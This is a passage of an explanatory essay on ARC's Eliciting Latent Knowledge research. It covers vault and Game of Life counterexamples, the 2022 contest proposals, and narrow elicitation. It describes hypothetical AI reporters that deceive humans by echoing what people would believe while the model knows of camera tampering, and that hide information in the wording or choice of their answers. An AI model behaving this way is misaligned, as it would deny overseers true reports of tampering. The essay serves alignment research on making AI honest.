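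Equal losses don't prove ignorance either. If the lamp in the example had only a 50% chance of coming on, a predictor that was certain about the replica would give the glint a probability of 0.5. Its loss would be 0.69 if the glint appeared, the same as with the real diamond and no glint. The predictor would know about the replica, but this detail of its forecast couldn't show that. The breaker would have to find another detail or keep the lamp on.

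### A world with every detail filled in

The vault story leaves many details unspecified, and a sceptic might suspect that the argument depends on this. Christiano and colleagues therefore built a version in the Game of Life, a simple artificial world devised by the mathematician John Conway. It is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, that changes in steps. The only rules are that a live cell with two or three live neighbours survives, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step.

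The humans in this story see only how many cells are alive in each square of 1,000 by 1,000, not the individual cells. From the way the counts change, they have come to believe there are objects, much as we infer an apple from a round, red, shiny patch. One object, called D, has a size of 5 and moves diagonally. If a D is at position (4, 10) at step 30, the humans expect it at (5, 11) at step 34. Another object, E, has a size of 13 and moves along rows or columns. The humans also speak of "active" regions, which grow and shrink at random and occasionally emit a D.

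The predictor starts with a probability for every history of the grid's cells that obeys the rules. It discards the histories whose counts differ from those observed so far, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and uses them to forecast later counts. The humans reason in the same way, but about histories of objects.

Each human object corresponds to an exact pattern of cells. D, for example, is the pattern that enthusiasts call a glider, five live cells that reappear one square further along the diagonal after four steps. (ARC later returned to this pattern in the Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, to study the reasons behind a model's predictions.)

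For simplicity, every question has the form "What is the probability that this object is at this location at this time?" The direct translator looks up the cell pattern for the object. It then adds up the probabilities of all the histories that have the pattern in that place at that time:

T = Σ p(s) · [s contains the pattern at that place and time]

Here s ranges over the histories, p(s) is the probability the predictor assigns to s, and the square bracket is 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if false.

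The human simulator also goes through the histories, but it keeps only the counts that the humans would see in each one. It works out how probable the humans would think it, from those counts, that the object is there, and takes the average:

H = Σ p(s) · h(the object is at that place and time, given the counts in s)

Here h is the humans' probability. Anything in a history that doesn't affect the counts drops out of H, however certain the predictor is of it.

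*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier version of the example, has a case where this matters. Its humans recognise gliders, "still life", which never changes, and "soup", which keeps changing seemingly at random. Their view is even coarser, with each count covering a square 10 million cells wide. To find out whether a region is empty, they send a glider through it, which flies on if the region is empty and stops if it isn't. They build thick walls of still life around the glider's path to protect it from interference. An adversary then turns a section of wall into soup that regulates its own cell counts to look like those of still life. The adversary can now get through and disturb the glider, while the humans believe their walls are intact and trust the result.

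Some invented numbers show how much the two reporters' answers can differ. Suppose the predictor assigns probability 0.95 to histories in which this section of wall is soup and 0.05 to histories in which it is still life. The counts are the same in all these histories, and from those counts the humans would be 99% sure of still life. If someone asks how likely the section is to be still life, the direct translator answers 0.05, while the human simulator answers 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.99.

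It is clear which answer is the right translation. A still life is defined exactly in terms of cells, as a pattern that is the same at the next step. The cells in this section of the grid keep changing, so it isn't a still life, and anyone who could see them could check. A question about exactly where the soup begins would be less suitable, because the humans' idea of soup may not include an exact boundary.

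The right translation can be much harder to identify with a realistic model of the world. In *Answering questions honestly given world-model mismatches*, Christiano gives the example of a hacked camera that shows a cat. He notes that it may be hard to tell from only this case and one with a real cat whether to translate directly or through the footage.

Comparing similar worlds helps distinguish the two translations. If the hack had been slightly clumsier, so that people could see something odd in the picture, the translation through the footage would change from "there is a cat" to something quite different, though the world had hardly changed. The intended translation would still report a hacked camera. Christiano finds this comparison appealing but couldn't turn it into a way to train a reporter. It isn't needed in the Game of Life, because the breaker can write out the dictionary from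 objects to cells.

An exact translation doesn't guarantee that the predictor knows about the soup. The wall's counts are the same with or without the soup, so they can't have led the predictor to favour soup, and forecasting them correctly doesn't show that it knows. The breaker has to add some earlier evidence to the story, such as counts that would be very unlikely unless the adversary's machinery had reached the wall. The breaker also has to add a later effect that the predictor forecasts, such as the guarded glider stopping because something came through the wall and hit it. If the wall had been intact, the glider would have flown on and this forecast would have scored badly. With both additions, the case has the same structure as the replica and its glint.

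The breaker must also explain why training might produce the human simulator. In ARC's version, the direct translator's dictionary has to specify every cell of every pattern, so a pattern with twice as many cells takes about twice as much space to write down and about twice as long to look for in a history. The humans' rules for how objects behave grow more slowly. If the objects are large enough, the human simulator may be both simpler and faster than the direct translator, so a training method that favours simple or fast reporters could pick the human simulator.

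### Central examples, and detail only on demand

A breaker rarely needs to go this far if the case is a central example of its kind, such as a thief quickly swapping the diamond. If the thief instead replaces the diamond's atoms over many years, it is unclear whether the diamond has been stolen.

The slow theft lacks several of the seven features. The new atoms are also carbon, so there is still a diamond on the pedestal at the end. People can disagree about whether it is the same diamond, so the question "Is the diamond in the room?" no longer has a plain meaning. "Yes" and "no" are also no longer very different answers, because two people could agree on where every atom is and still disagree about which answer to give. The new diamond looks just like the old one, so the predictor can predict the footage without distinguishing them. The quick swap has none of these problems, because it ends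 with the real diamond in the thief's bag and a piece of glass on the pedestal.

The fact should also matter to the people asking. ARC requires a counterexample to show that the model hid something important. If a predictor represents the position of every speck of dust in the vault, a reporter will get many facts wrong, but most of those errors won't matter to the owner.

Almost everything else about the imagined world can stay unspecified. ARC's example is who is president in 2024, which has no plausible bearing on whether a training method works. For its first counterexample in the vault, ARC specified only how the predictor makes its forecasts and how the people who label the training data answer questions.

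Leaving the rest open saves work, and it also lets the breaker try to defeat many methods with a single counterexample. The builder usually starts with a broad idea that could lead to many methods, such as training only on cases where people are confident. The builder fills in more details of one method only if the breaker struggles to find a counterexample that defeats them all, and the breaker then has to defeat only that method.

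When somebody doubts a counterexample, the breaker adds detail to it. Christiano is willing to make any part of a story more concrete, but only a limited number of times, because a model may have a billion parameters and nobody can specify them one by one. ARC says the Game of Life example is unusually detailed.

In the glint example, a builder might doubt that people would miss the glint, and the breaker can answer by saying how faint and brief it is. A builder might also ask why the predictor gave the glint a probability of 0.98. The breaker then has to describe the computation that produced that number.

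## Settling whether the predictor really knew

If the predictor computed the 0.98 using a rule of thumb about lamps, the builder can fairly deny that the predictor knew about the replica. But this answers only one version of the case, and the breaker can change the details and try again.

The breaker has to add details that the predictor uses and people miss. A more visible trace of the swap makes it more plausible that the predictor knew about it, but if people can see the trace too, the human simulator will report the swap and the case will no longer show a failure.

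### The predictor used a shortcut

Suppose a motor in the vault drives an arm that can swap the diamond for a glass replica. The predictor forecasts the replica's glint, and the reporter answers that the diamond is in the room. The builder says the predictor has only learned that a glint tends to appear after this motor runs, so it need not represent the swap internally.

This is a good answer if the breaker has described only ordinary runs. The case then lacks a feature of the computation that robustly correlates with the swap, because if the arm jams, the motor can run without the stone being replaced by a replica.

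To repair the case, the breaker can add situations in which the motor's activity doesn't match whether a swap happens. For example, some action sequences could overload the arm so that it jams, while others could open a hatch and let a thief swap the stone by hand. The table compares a predictor that uses only the motor with one that computes whether a swap will happen. As before, a replica always glints and a diamond never does.

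| What happens | Share of cases | Motor-only probability of a glint | Loss | Swap-tracking probability of a glint | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Motor runs, arm swaps the stone | 45% | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Motor runs, arm jams | 5% | 0.9 | 2.30 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Motor off, thief swaps the stone by hand | 5% | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Motor off, no swap | 45% | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

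The two predictors are hard to tell apart in the top row, because both predict the glint and both would have scored badly if the real diamond had been there. When the arm jams, the motor runs just as before but the diamond stays, and only the swap-tracking forecast changes. The motor-only predictor has an average loss of 0.33 nats, compared with 0.02 for the swap-tracking predictor, so training favors the latter. If the breaker specifies a predictor that gets all four rows right, the builder can no longer attribute its forecasts to the motor.

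The builder might say that the predictor has just learned more shortcuts, including one for jams and one for hatches. The breaker can add more ways to swap a diamond, and at some point, though nobody can say exactly where, a collection of shortcuts that handles all of them functions the same way as a representation of the swap.

The breaker's task is easier if they start with a predictor that models the mechanism. If Christiano and colleagues' Bayes net predicts a diamond on camera because a robber will tamper with the camera, the probabilities of some of its variables must reflect the tampering. The builder can't object that real networks often rely on rules of thumb, because the method has to work in the worst case.

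Sometimes the breaker has to change the question instead. *Is ELK enough?* describes an AI whose sensors end up showing it a simulation. The predictor could then stop tracking the real diamond and reuse the same variable for the simulated one. Its forecasts would stay accurate because the sensor readings no longer depend on the real diamond. Even a perfect reporter couldn't extract the real diamond's location from this predictor, so solving ELK might not be enough to find the diamond in clear-cut cases.

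But the predictor can get away with not working out what happens in the real vault only if it knows that the sensors won't go back to showing it. The breaker can therefore ask whether anyone has tampered with the sensors. A reporter that answers "no" has clearly failed, and a "yes" gives the owner enough information to reject the plan.

### The tampering fooled the predictor too

A trusted person who operates the vault and tries to fool an observer has an advantage, because the operator chose the trick. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a person could find. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. The observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the camera is fine.

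Suppose the reporter also answers that nobody tampered with the camera. The builder can say that the predictor missed flaw 9 as well, so an honest reporter would have given the same answer. If so, the builder wins. The predictor may have forecast a diamond on the screen only because the earlier footage showed one. Its loss is low, but it would have been just as low if nobody had touched the camera. The case therefore lacks the last of the seven features, a forecast that scores much better in the real world than it would if the reporter's answer were right.

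The breaker can try to repair this by giving flaw 9 a side effect. For example, exploiting it might make the clock in the corner of the picture skip a second without people noticing. A predictor that tracks the exploit might give the skip a probability of 0.98, for a loss of 0.02 nats, while one fooled by the trick might give it 0.01, for a loss of 4.61 nats. If the players have already agreed on the predictor's details, the clock could prove either of them right. Otherwise, the breaker can choose a predictor that gives the skip a high probability.

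The same excuse causes trouble in training, because the operator knows about the tampering and labels it correctly even when the tampering fools the predictor. Training then penalizes the direct translator for honestly reporting the predictor's mistaken belief. Christiano and colleagues accept this and hope the translator at least avoids unnecessary penalties.

But the operator's labels give the translator no advantage over the bad reporter described earlier, which makes the best inferences it can with human concepts. In training, both give wrong answers only when the predictor has missed the operator's trick.

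### The reporter can't read the relevant part

ARC pictures the predictor as working in two stages. It first infers what is happening, then turns the result into a video. The reporter reads the first stage. A commenter on ARC's contest announcement asked how anyone knows that the second stage doesn't do serious computation too. If it does, the AI as a whole could know about a theft that even the direct translator couldn't report.

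For example, the early stage might record only that the vault's arm will make a series of movements. While drawing the video, the later stage computes that these movements put a replica on the pedestal. The reporter receives only the list of movements and answers that the diamond is there. The builder says this was the honest answer, given what the reporter had to translate.

The breaker can agree with all of that and still win. ARC's formal goal concerns the whole modified model, which answers questions after it has produced all its other outputs. The seven features likewise concern computation anywhere in the AI. All seven are present, so the breaker has nothing to repair. The builder chose where to attach the reporter, so the builder must move it.

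The commenter wondered whether ARC was just giving the later stage few parameters, which would limit how much reasoning it could do. But having so few parameters may make the predictor worse, and ARC wants the modified model to predict about as well as the original.

The builder could instead let the reporter read both stages, but that would give it the forecast video, which the human simulator needs. Several contest entrants instead proposed penalising reporters for using too many parts of the predictor. They reasoned that the human simulator needs the forecast observations, while the direct translator needs the intermediate results that lead to them. If the predictor detects the theft only at the end, a penalty on reading the late parts would penalise the direct translator too.

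A reporter can also recompute facts that it can't read from the predictor. In one of ARC's methods, the reporter gets the earlier footage, the actions and the random noise from which the predictor generates its description of the world. It has to recompute anything else it needs, and the method penalizes it for the time this takes. So the reporter may still be able to report a fact from a part of the network it can't read, though this may take a lot of computation.

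### Nobody computed the consequence

Suppose a thief hides the diamond in one of a thousand lockers and leaves a monitor in the vault displaying an encrypted message that contains the locker's number. The predictor learned the decryption key from earlier footage. It correctly predicts that the monitor will keep showing the same string of letters. The reporter answers that the diamond is still on the pedestal.

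The breaker argues that the predictor had both the message and the key, which together determine where the diamond is. The builder replies that the predictor never decrypted the message, since it could forecast an unchanging string of letters without doing so.

The builder is right about this version. The locker's number makes no difference to the footage, and no feature of the computation tracks it. The predictor knows the number under the broad definition from earlier, which counts anything someone could work out from its internal state, but not under the narrow one.

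The broad definition could also require a method to recover an encrypted message when the predictor has never seen the key. The encrypted text might allow only one original message, which somebody with enough time could find, but finding it might take more computation than training the predictor did. ARC requires the modified model to run about as fast as the original, so no method could meet a standard that counted this as knowledge. With the key, decryption takes little computation, and people may feel that the predictor should count as knowing the message. Other ciphers fall between these extremes, and a breaker who relies on one of them has to defend a cut-off.

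Giving the locker's number an effect on the footage is simpler. Suppose each locker's lock makes the vault's lights flicker in its own pattern, too faintly for people to see, and the lock on the locker named in the message will engage tonight. A predictor that hasn't decrypted the message can do no better than give each pattern a probability of 1 in 1,000, for a loss of 6.9 nats. One that gives the right pattern a probability of 0.98 has a loss of 0.02 nats. If the message is the only clue to the locker, the second predictor must have extracted the number from it, and a reporter whose answer is that the diamond is on the pedestal is clearly wrong.

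Derek Shiller, a prize-winner in ARC's contest, pointed out that the line between computed and uncomputed facts may be blurred in practice. An AI probably won't explicitly record everything it believes. Some of its beliefs may lie in the pattern of its representations, or in what is missing from them. A reporter would have to infer these, as a film viewer infers that a few hours have passed between scenes. Shiller worries that the reporter may infer too much, filling gaps with plausible guesses instead of reporting what the AI believes.

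The predictor's forecasts can also help settle whether it knew a fact. A predictor might have no explicit record that a pedestal is solid, yet always forecast that a stone placed on it will stay up. If it would forecast that the stone falls when the pedestal is hollow, its forecasts depend on the pedestal being solid, and the breaker can use the case. If the reporter had to invent the fact to fill a gap, the builder has a fair excuse.

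### The predictor represented the theft without believing in it

Shiller's other challenge is that an AI may represent things it doesn't believe. To predict what people will do, the vault's AI may keep track of what the thief thinks is happening, what a guard thinks, and what other would-be thieves might later conclude. It might even simulate what a superintelligent AI with access to the same sensors would think. Some of these opinions will be false.

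Suppose the breaker points to a number inside the predictor that is high when the diamond is in the thief's bag. The builder says this number represents the thief's belief that the diamond is there. The predictor uses it to forecast whether the thief will run or keep searching, and can do this without sharing the belief.

The number correlates with the diamond's location because thieves are usually right about what they have stolen. But it lowers the loss by matching what the thief believes rather than the diamond's location, so the case lacks the causal link that ARC asks for.

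The breaker can repair the case with a decoy. The thief grabs a piece of glass, believes it is the diamond, and runs. If the predictor forecasts both the running thief and the sparkle of the real diamond on its pedestal, it must be representing the thief's belief and the diamond's location separately. The representation it uses to forecast the sparkle is the one that tracks where the diamond actually is, according to the predictor. Once the breaker has identified that representation, the original theft is a clear case again, because the forecast light on the pedestal depends on the diamond being gone, whatever the thief believes.

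Shiller's challenge also gives the breaker a new kind of bad reporter. Suppose the predictor simulates another AI that sees the footage but not the planned actions, and that the two agree throughout training. A reporter that reads out the simulated AI's opinions gets a perfect score. Later, the vault carries out a plan that hacks the camera. The predictor predicts the hack from the planned actions, but the simulated AI doesn't, so the reporter answers that all is well. This is a clear failure even though the reporter doesn't simulate a human.

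The challenge is harder to meet if the predictor has no single view. Shiller considers an AI whose opinions are spread over several specialised sub-agents, and compares it to the US Senate. Joe Manchin was often the deciding vote at the time, so asking him might have been a good way to find out what the Senate collectively believed, but it could stop working after the next election. A reporter might likewise learn to consult one sub-agent that happened to be reliable in training.

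The breaker can use this predictor if all the sub-agents agree that the diamond is gone, or if one of them plainly controls the forecast. If they are evenly split, it is unclear what the predictor as a whole believes, and the breaker should pick another case.

### No argument could convince a person

Now suppose the predictor is a Bayes net with billions of variables, none of which a person would recognise. It has forecast the vault's footage accurately for years. Tonight's forecast depends on the diamond being gone, but nobody could explain why in human terms. The reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe, and the builder argues that a belief nobody could justify to a person isn't knowledge.

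Alex Ray raised a related question in posts on debate, a training method in which AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge. Ray imagined two AI barristers, one trying to persuade the human to approve the vault's plan and the other to reject it. Debate has trouble with obfuscated arguments, which are too tangled for anyone to find the flaw. Ray thought the vault case might avoid this problem, because the missing fact is simple and would change the human's mind.

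Someone replying for ARC agreed that the human might need only a small piece of the predictor's computation to judge the situation. It is hard to show that it is the right piece, because the whole computation may be astronomically large, other small pieces would lead the human to different verdicts, and there may be no short proof of which one to trust. To win the debate honestly, a barrister would have to argue that the entire Bayes net explains reality well, and then that it implies the diamond is gone.

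ELK doesn't require the model to win that argument. The human asks about a particular piece, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal, and the model should report what that piece was instead of inventing something else. Ray, who had thought of the system as choosing which pieces to present, said this was the missing point.

The builder's objection therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing. None of the seven features requires an argument that would persuade a person, and the right answer only has to be plain to someone who could see the whole situation. The builder is using "know" in the demanding sense that Prior found in Plato, where anyone who knows a thing can explain it. By that standard, the method would pass even if the reporter denied a theft that the predictor relied on in every forecast.

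The breaker should still include the predictor's record of accurate forecasts in the story. Otherwise, the builder could say that the predictor's belief about the diamond was a lucky guess.

### What decided ARC's contest

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) held a contest in early 2022 that is a good place to check how often these disputes arise. Of the 197 proposals ARC received, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 got honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. ARC had offered up to $50,000 for a proposal it hadn't considered that either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break, but it found that most submissions explored approaches it already knew.

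ARC gave a prize to a proposal if it thought the proposal dealt with every counterexample published so far. It then described the main families of proposals, which covered about 90% of the submissions, and what defeats each family. This table lists five of these families.

| Proposal | How it goes wrong | What the breaker assumes | Award |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Penalise reporters that another model could adapt to predict people | Training finds a human simulator in scrambled form, which no other model can adapt | Human simulation is so much simpler and faster than translation that even the scrambled version is cheaper | Honorable mention |
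| Penalise answers that change a lot when the predictor's state changes a little | The predictor stores sentences, so inserting "not" is a small change that reverses the meaning | Small internal changes can stand for large changes in the world | Prize |
| Penalise reporters for using many parts of the predictor | On some inputs, fewer parts are enough to work out what people will believe than to work out the truth | Human beliefs are sometimes cheaper to look up than facts | Prize |
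| Compress the predictor's state before the reporter sees it | The compressor works out what people would believe and stores the state in those terms | There is a cheap way to approximate the best such encoding | Prize |
| Train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors | The predictor adopts a new way of predicting, and a human simulator is easier to add for it than a new translator | No gradual path connects the old way of predicting with the new one | Prize |

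These assumptions concern complexity, speed and the way the predictor stores information. ARC isn't sure that they all hold. It calls it unclear whether the counterexample to compression is computationally feasible, since the most naive version has to go through every possible world.

In ARC's account, no verdict depends on a doubt about whether the predictor knew. The closest case is its discussion of rewarding reporters for answers that help a person predict later footage. ARC says that pursuing this idea leads back to cases where the predictor can identify successful tampering before it knows the truth. But "knows" here only describes the order in which the predictor works things out, and ARC gives no sign that anyone disputed it.

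The contest rules made such disputes unlikely. Entrants had to assume that the predictor's Bayes net accurately reflects features of reality that are missing from the human's, and therefore that the predictor knew more. The results support ARC's claim that researchers can reject many methods without defining knowledge. They are much weaker evidence about how easily people would agree on what a predictor knows without being told how it works.

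### Hidden messages in the answers

Sixteen of the individuals or teams on the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) list proposed training the reporter to be useful to another AI, making this the largest family of prize-winning proposals. ARC's treatment of these proposals shows how it separated prizes from honorable mentions.

The idea responds to the reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers. That reporter's answers vary, but another AI would struggle to use them, whereas honest answers seem to carry information in a simple and useful form. So the builder trains a second AI that sees the reporter's answers and, in the most common version, has to guess the predictor's internal activity. The builder rewards the reporter when the second AI guesses well, and limits the second AI's computing power so that it can't decode answers that are only random-looking functions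 of the predictor's state.

ARC's simplest counterexample is a reporter that hides information about the predictor's state in its wording. If it can phrase each answer in 16 equally natural ways, the choice of phrasing carries 4 bits, and a hundred answers carry 400. The content of the answers can still match what a human would believe.

The reporter can also encode information in its answers to questions that people can't settle. Suppose the true answer to such a question is "yes" 90% of the time. An honest answer then carries about 0.47 bits on average, while an answer chosen to fit a code can carry a full bit, so the reporter scores higher by ignoring the truth. ARC thinks that channels like these are essentially always available, so the breaker needs almost no new assumptions. A proposal that this counterexample defeated received only an honorable mention.

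Many entrants anticipated the problem. Some removed the wording or asked only questions with a few possible answers. Others checked the answers against each other, so that a reporter couldn't make up each one independently. For instance, the answer that no thief came in would conflict with the answer that the thief used the roof.

To get past these checks, the reporter has to put its message into the choice of a whole consistent story. Suppose five stories fit the footage. In one, nothing happened, and in the other four a thief came in by the roof or the door and either hacked the camera or put a screen in front of it. All five pass the checks, so the choice among them can carry up to 2.3 bits.

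ARC's example of a question the reporter is free to answer in any way is what is happening on the dark side of the moon, which has no bearing on its other answers. The builder can avoid this by asking only relevant questions. Tampering is harder to exclude, because footage that someone may have faked always leaves many details open, including whether anyone tampered at all. The reporter may therefore answer that question with whatever suits its code.

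The reporter's final error is equally clear in both counterexamples, because it denies that there was a hack while the predictor relies on that hack to forecast the footage. But the counterexample with whole stories works only if the reporter can find a suitable story and the second AI can decode it, both without too much computation. ARC considered this a substantial extra assumption about the world, so it gave prizes to the proposals that forced the breaker to make it.

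ARC says it made "many fuzzy judgment calls" about what counted as a new assumption, applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, and no doubt made plenty of mistakes, which it had no time to correct. For example, some proposals penalised reporters for using many parts of the predictor. The counterexample to some of these had the same structure as one in the original report but was not technically the same, so it was unclear whether they deserved a prize. Most of these proposals had other ingredients that required a more complex counterexample, so ARC rarely had to decide.

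## Questions that have no clear answer

Two players can agree about everything the predictor knows and still disagree about whether the reporter answered correctly. In the slow theft, a thief replaces the diamond atom by atom. Describing the predictor's computation in more detail won't settle the disagreement, because the doubt is about what the question means.

### What narrow elicitation covers

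ARC avoids most of these disputes by aiming only at narrow elicitation. Christiano and colleagues define this as getting right answers to questions that already mean something to the person asking, when the answer would be clear to anyone who knew all the facts. The question "Is the diamond in the room?" qualifies after a quick theft but not after the slow one, so a breaker has to check the question and the situation together.

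The reporter doesn't have to do the harder jobs of deciding how to extend a concept to a case its users never considered or teaching people new concepts. ARC accepts that important events may therefore happen that people have no way to ask about. If somebody asks why such an event happened, ARC is content with the answer "chance", by which it means everything that people don't model and treat as noise.

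### Why the scene looks normal

Suppose an AI forecasts that cameras will show healthy people going about their lives tomorrow. Anyone who sees the forecast will imagine a simple story in which the AI met people's needs, they carried on as usual, and working cameras recorded them. But the same footage could come from a camera pointed at a moving picture, from robots built to look human, or from the original people with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

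In the alternative stories, someone has to work to make the scene look normal. A person looks much the same from day to day without anyone's help, but a moving picture could show almost anything, and it shows ordinary life only if someone makes sure of it.

ARC decides which errors matter by asking whether the reporter's answers distinguish the ordinary causal history of a scene from a different history that would produce the same observations. Suppose someone asks why the woman on camera looks like the woman who was there yesterday. Normally the reason is that she is the same woman and people change little in a day. If kidnappers have replaced her with a double, a reporter that gives the normal reason has failed. It doesn't have to describe the kidnapping, which may involve technology that people wouldn't understand. ARC would even accept "it just happened by chance", because the listener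 at least learns that the normal reason is false.

The test is informal, and ARC applies it case by case. If people disagree about what a thing is, the breaker can rescue a doubtful counterexample by asking why the thing looks the way it does.

### Five border cases

Although ARC sets border cases aside in its research game, it discusses several to show what it wants from a reporter.

In one example, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and Bob says "7" because tiny machines in his brain influenced a neuron. If someone asks why Bob said 7, ARC accepts the answer "randomness". People expected no other explanation, and they know as little about the detailed chemistry of neurons as about that of the machines.

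Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time people have an explanation, which is that Bob knows the capital and is inclined to answer honestly. The explanation refers to something real in Bob's brain, even if nobody knows exactly how memory works. Suppose that part of the brain is gone, and a tiny machine computes the answer and makes Bob say it. It is then unambiguously wrong to say that Bob answered "Paris" because he learned it in school. The machines interfere with Bob's neurons in both cases, but they replace a cause that people had in mind only in the second.

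A predictor might describe the world as constantly changing fields, with no lasting objects. Someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. If nobody has touched the chair, the reporter should say "yes", because people explain why it looks the same at 7:06 as it did at 7:05 by assuming it is the same chair. If somebody secretly swapped it for a lookalike at 7:05, it clearly doesn't look the same because nothing has happened to it, so that explanation is wrong.

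That answer is also wrong if somebody replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, although people may then disagree about whether it is the same chair. Similarly, ARC doesn't much care whether the ship of Theseus, whose parts people gradually replace, is still the same ship. It wants the reporter to give the right reason why the ship looks the same, which is that people tend to choose new parts similar to the old ones. A breaker could also ask whether the diamond looks the same because nobody has touched it, but would still have to show that the predictor knew about the replacement.

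Miasma is a harder example. The predictor knows that viruses cause flu, while its human overseers blame miasma, or bad air. ARC would never accept a counterexample about miasma as compelling, because the overseers' idea of it isn't detailed enough to make answers unambiguous. But if ten people fell ill after a party, and miasma were the overseers' only explanation for such clusters, ARC would still want the reporter to say that miasma was present, since something real does cause the clusters. If a bioterrorist had found the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, ARC wouldn't want the reporter to say that miasma was present, because the poisoner only happened to produce the same pattern. A breaker who wants a clear failure can instead ask whether anybody poisoned the guests.

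ARC also imagines asking an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch. ARC doesn't expect a reporter to say whether the result is a strawberry, since it is unclear which patterns of atoms count. But people can ask where it came from. An ordinary strawberry comes from a plant, which grew from the seed of an earlier plant. If it is unclear whether something counts as a strawberry plant, perhaps because the AI assembled it with the right DNA, people can keep tracing back until they reach a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. The reporter may say that the atoms of the new strawberry came together at random, or that something beyond human understanding happened, but it would be clearly wrong to say that somebody picked it from a plant.

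Tracing the history this way means we don't have to teach an AI exactly which patterns of atoms are strawberries. But a person who insists on an ordinary history will reject the manufactured strawberry even if it is just as good to eat.

In one case from the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, a builder installs sensors in randomly chosen ways and trains a model to predict a sensor's readings from its description. The builder then has the model predict what many sensors that were never installed would show, hoping that a person who sees all the predictions will notice any tampering.

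Suppose the vault's AI searches for sensors and tampers with every one it finds. Someone asks what a camera behind the pedestal would have shown. If the camera had been there, the AI would have found it and made it show a diamond, so "a diamond" may be the correct answer even though the pedestal is empty. The person may have meant a camera that the AI would leave alone, but they didn't say so, and every sensor in the training data was a real one that the AI could find. The breaker therefore can't count the answer as a clear failure. The breaker can still ask whether the diamond is on the pedestal, or whether the imagined camera's picture would have shown what was really in the room, since "yes" would be wrong in either case.

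### Leaving the hard questions for later

The owner of a powerful AI would still have to choose between plans, even with a reporter that answered every clear question correctly. The obvious question, "How good are the consequences of this plan?", is far outside narrow elicitation. Judging the distant future might require deciding, for instance, whether an alien form of life matters morally, and people may not yet have the concepts to do that.

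ARC thinks there is a good chance that clear questions are enough anyway. If AI systems keep people safe and give them room to become wiser, people can leave the hard questions to their future selves. Christiano and colleagues sketch how an AI could choose actions on this basis:

1. The AI considers many possible worlds, such as one in which it locks the door tonight and one in which it doesn't. Each contains a version of its owner tomorrow.
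2. The owner asks clear questions about what happened to these people over the 24 hours. If one of them missed a meal, the owner might prefer another. The owner picks the person whose decisions they would trust most, usually a near-future self but possibly someone else.
3. The AI predicts whom that person would pick in turn, and so on through a long series.
4. The AI takes the action that it predicts the last person in the series would like best.

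Each member of the series needs to look only one step ahead, and later members may have learned enough to judge the distant future.

Small errors could build up along the way. ARC replies that people already run this risk, because the choices they make each day affect who makes the choices the next day. It argues that whether the process ends well is much the same question without AI, but doesn't claim that it does end well.

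ARC doesn't expect an AI to predict in any detail what people in the distant future will think. Whatever those people want, they will be unhappy if they have no power to get it. The AI can therefore keep people safe, acquire influence on their behalf, and wait for them to decide how to use it. An unaligned AI seeking power would have to plan over equally long periods, so ARC hopes that an aligned AI of equal ability could compete with it.

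The argument depends on assumptions that no reporter can guarantee. It must be fairly easy to keep people safe and reasonably happy while the AI is acquiring influence. People must also be content with AI systems that provide the basics and otherwise mostly wait for instructions. If protecting people took a lot of resources, an AI that didn't protect them could outcompete one that did, even though the careful AI had answered every question honestly.

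ARC would start with narrow elicitation even if safety eventually required more. The argument about future selves is another reason for ARC not to reject a method just because it fails on unclear questions.

### Manipulation that looks like chance

The machines that made Bob say 7 were harmless, but a method that is allowed to leave them out of its report is also allowed to leave out more dangerous influences. ARC gives the example of a ten-second advertisement, carefully chosen by a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible to exist. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them.

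The viewer would never have noticed anything wrong. They ate well, nobody hurt them, and they sincerely approve of the result. People don't understand how an advertisement could change someone's values years later, so they treat the effect as noise, and narrow elicitation doesn't require the reporter to mention it. ARC concedes that the kinds of approaches in its report probably couldn't detect such manipulation.

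The proposed remedy relies on the fact that this kind of change is rare unless somebody selects their actions very carefully. Before watching, the viewer has no strong preference among the advertisements they might see. The AI should therefore consider what the viewer would conclude across all the possible worlds that looked equally good beforehand, instead of relying on the one where the marketer chose the advertisement.

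As an invented example, suppose there are 1,000 advertisements that look equally harmless, including the marketer's. A viewer would give a future full of paperclips 100 points out of 100 after seeing the marketer's advertisement, and 0 after seeing any of the others. An AI that consults only the viewer who saw the marketer's advertisement scores this future at 100, while an AI that averages over all the viewers scores it at 0.1. Averaging lowers the score even if nobody understands how the advertisement works or knows that it was manipulative.

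The average can also mislead. ARC imagines that small changes to the atmosphere would drive people mad too gradually for an observer to notice. If most possible atmospheres have this effect, the average mostly reflects the conclusions of people who have gone mad. ARC would correct for this by giving more weight to conditions like those humans are adapted to. It wouldn't simply trust whatever happens when the AI does nothing, because somebody else may already be manipulating people in that world.

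It might be easier for an AI to make people satisfied than to do what they want, which could involve something as hard as making money in a competitive economy. ARC proposes having people in one possible future judge another, so that an AI can't raise a future's score by manipulating the people who live in it.

Defending against the marketer is harder. The AI has to work out what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently. ARC doesn't know whether an AI could answer such questions and says they may go a step beyond ELK. They resemble the question about the imagined camera, where it was unclear which changes to the world to include. The remedy for a gap in narrow elicitation may therefore depend on questions that narrow elicitation doesn't cover. ARC calls the remedy its current best guess and says it needs much more work.

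### Where a concept stops applying

Some critics doubt that anyone can separate the clear questions from the unclear ones without first solving the harder problem of learning human values. Miles (2022), in *Robert Miles's Shortform*, argues that an AI can't learn to extend human concepts without learning those values. ELK is supposed to avoid values by asking only factual questions and leaving the decisions to people. But people adjust their concepts in very strange situations, and how they do so depends on their values. Answers to factual questions don't contain that information.

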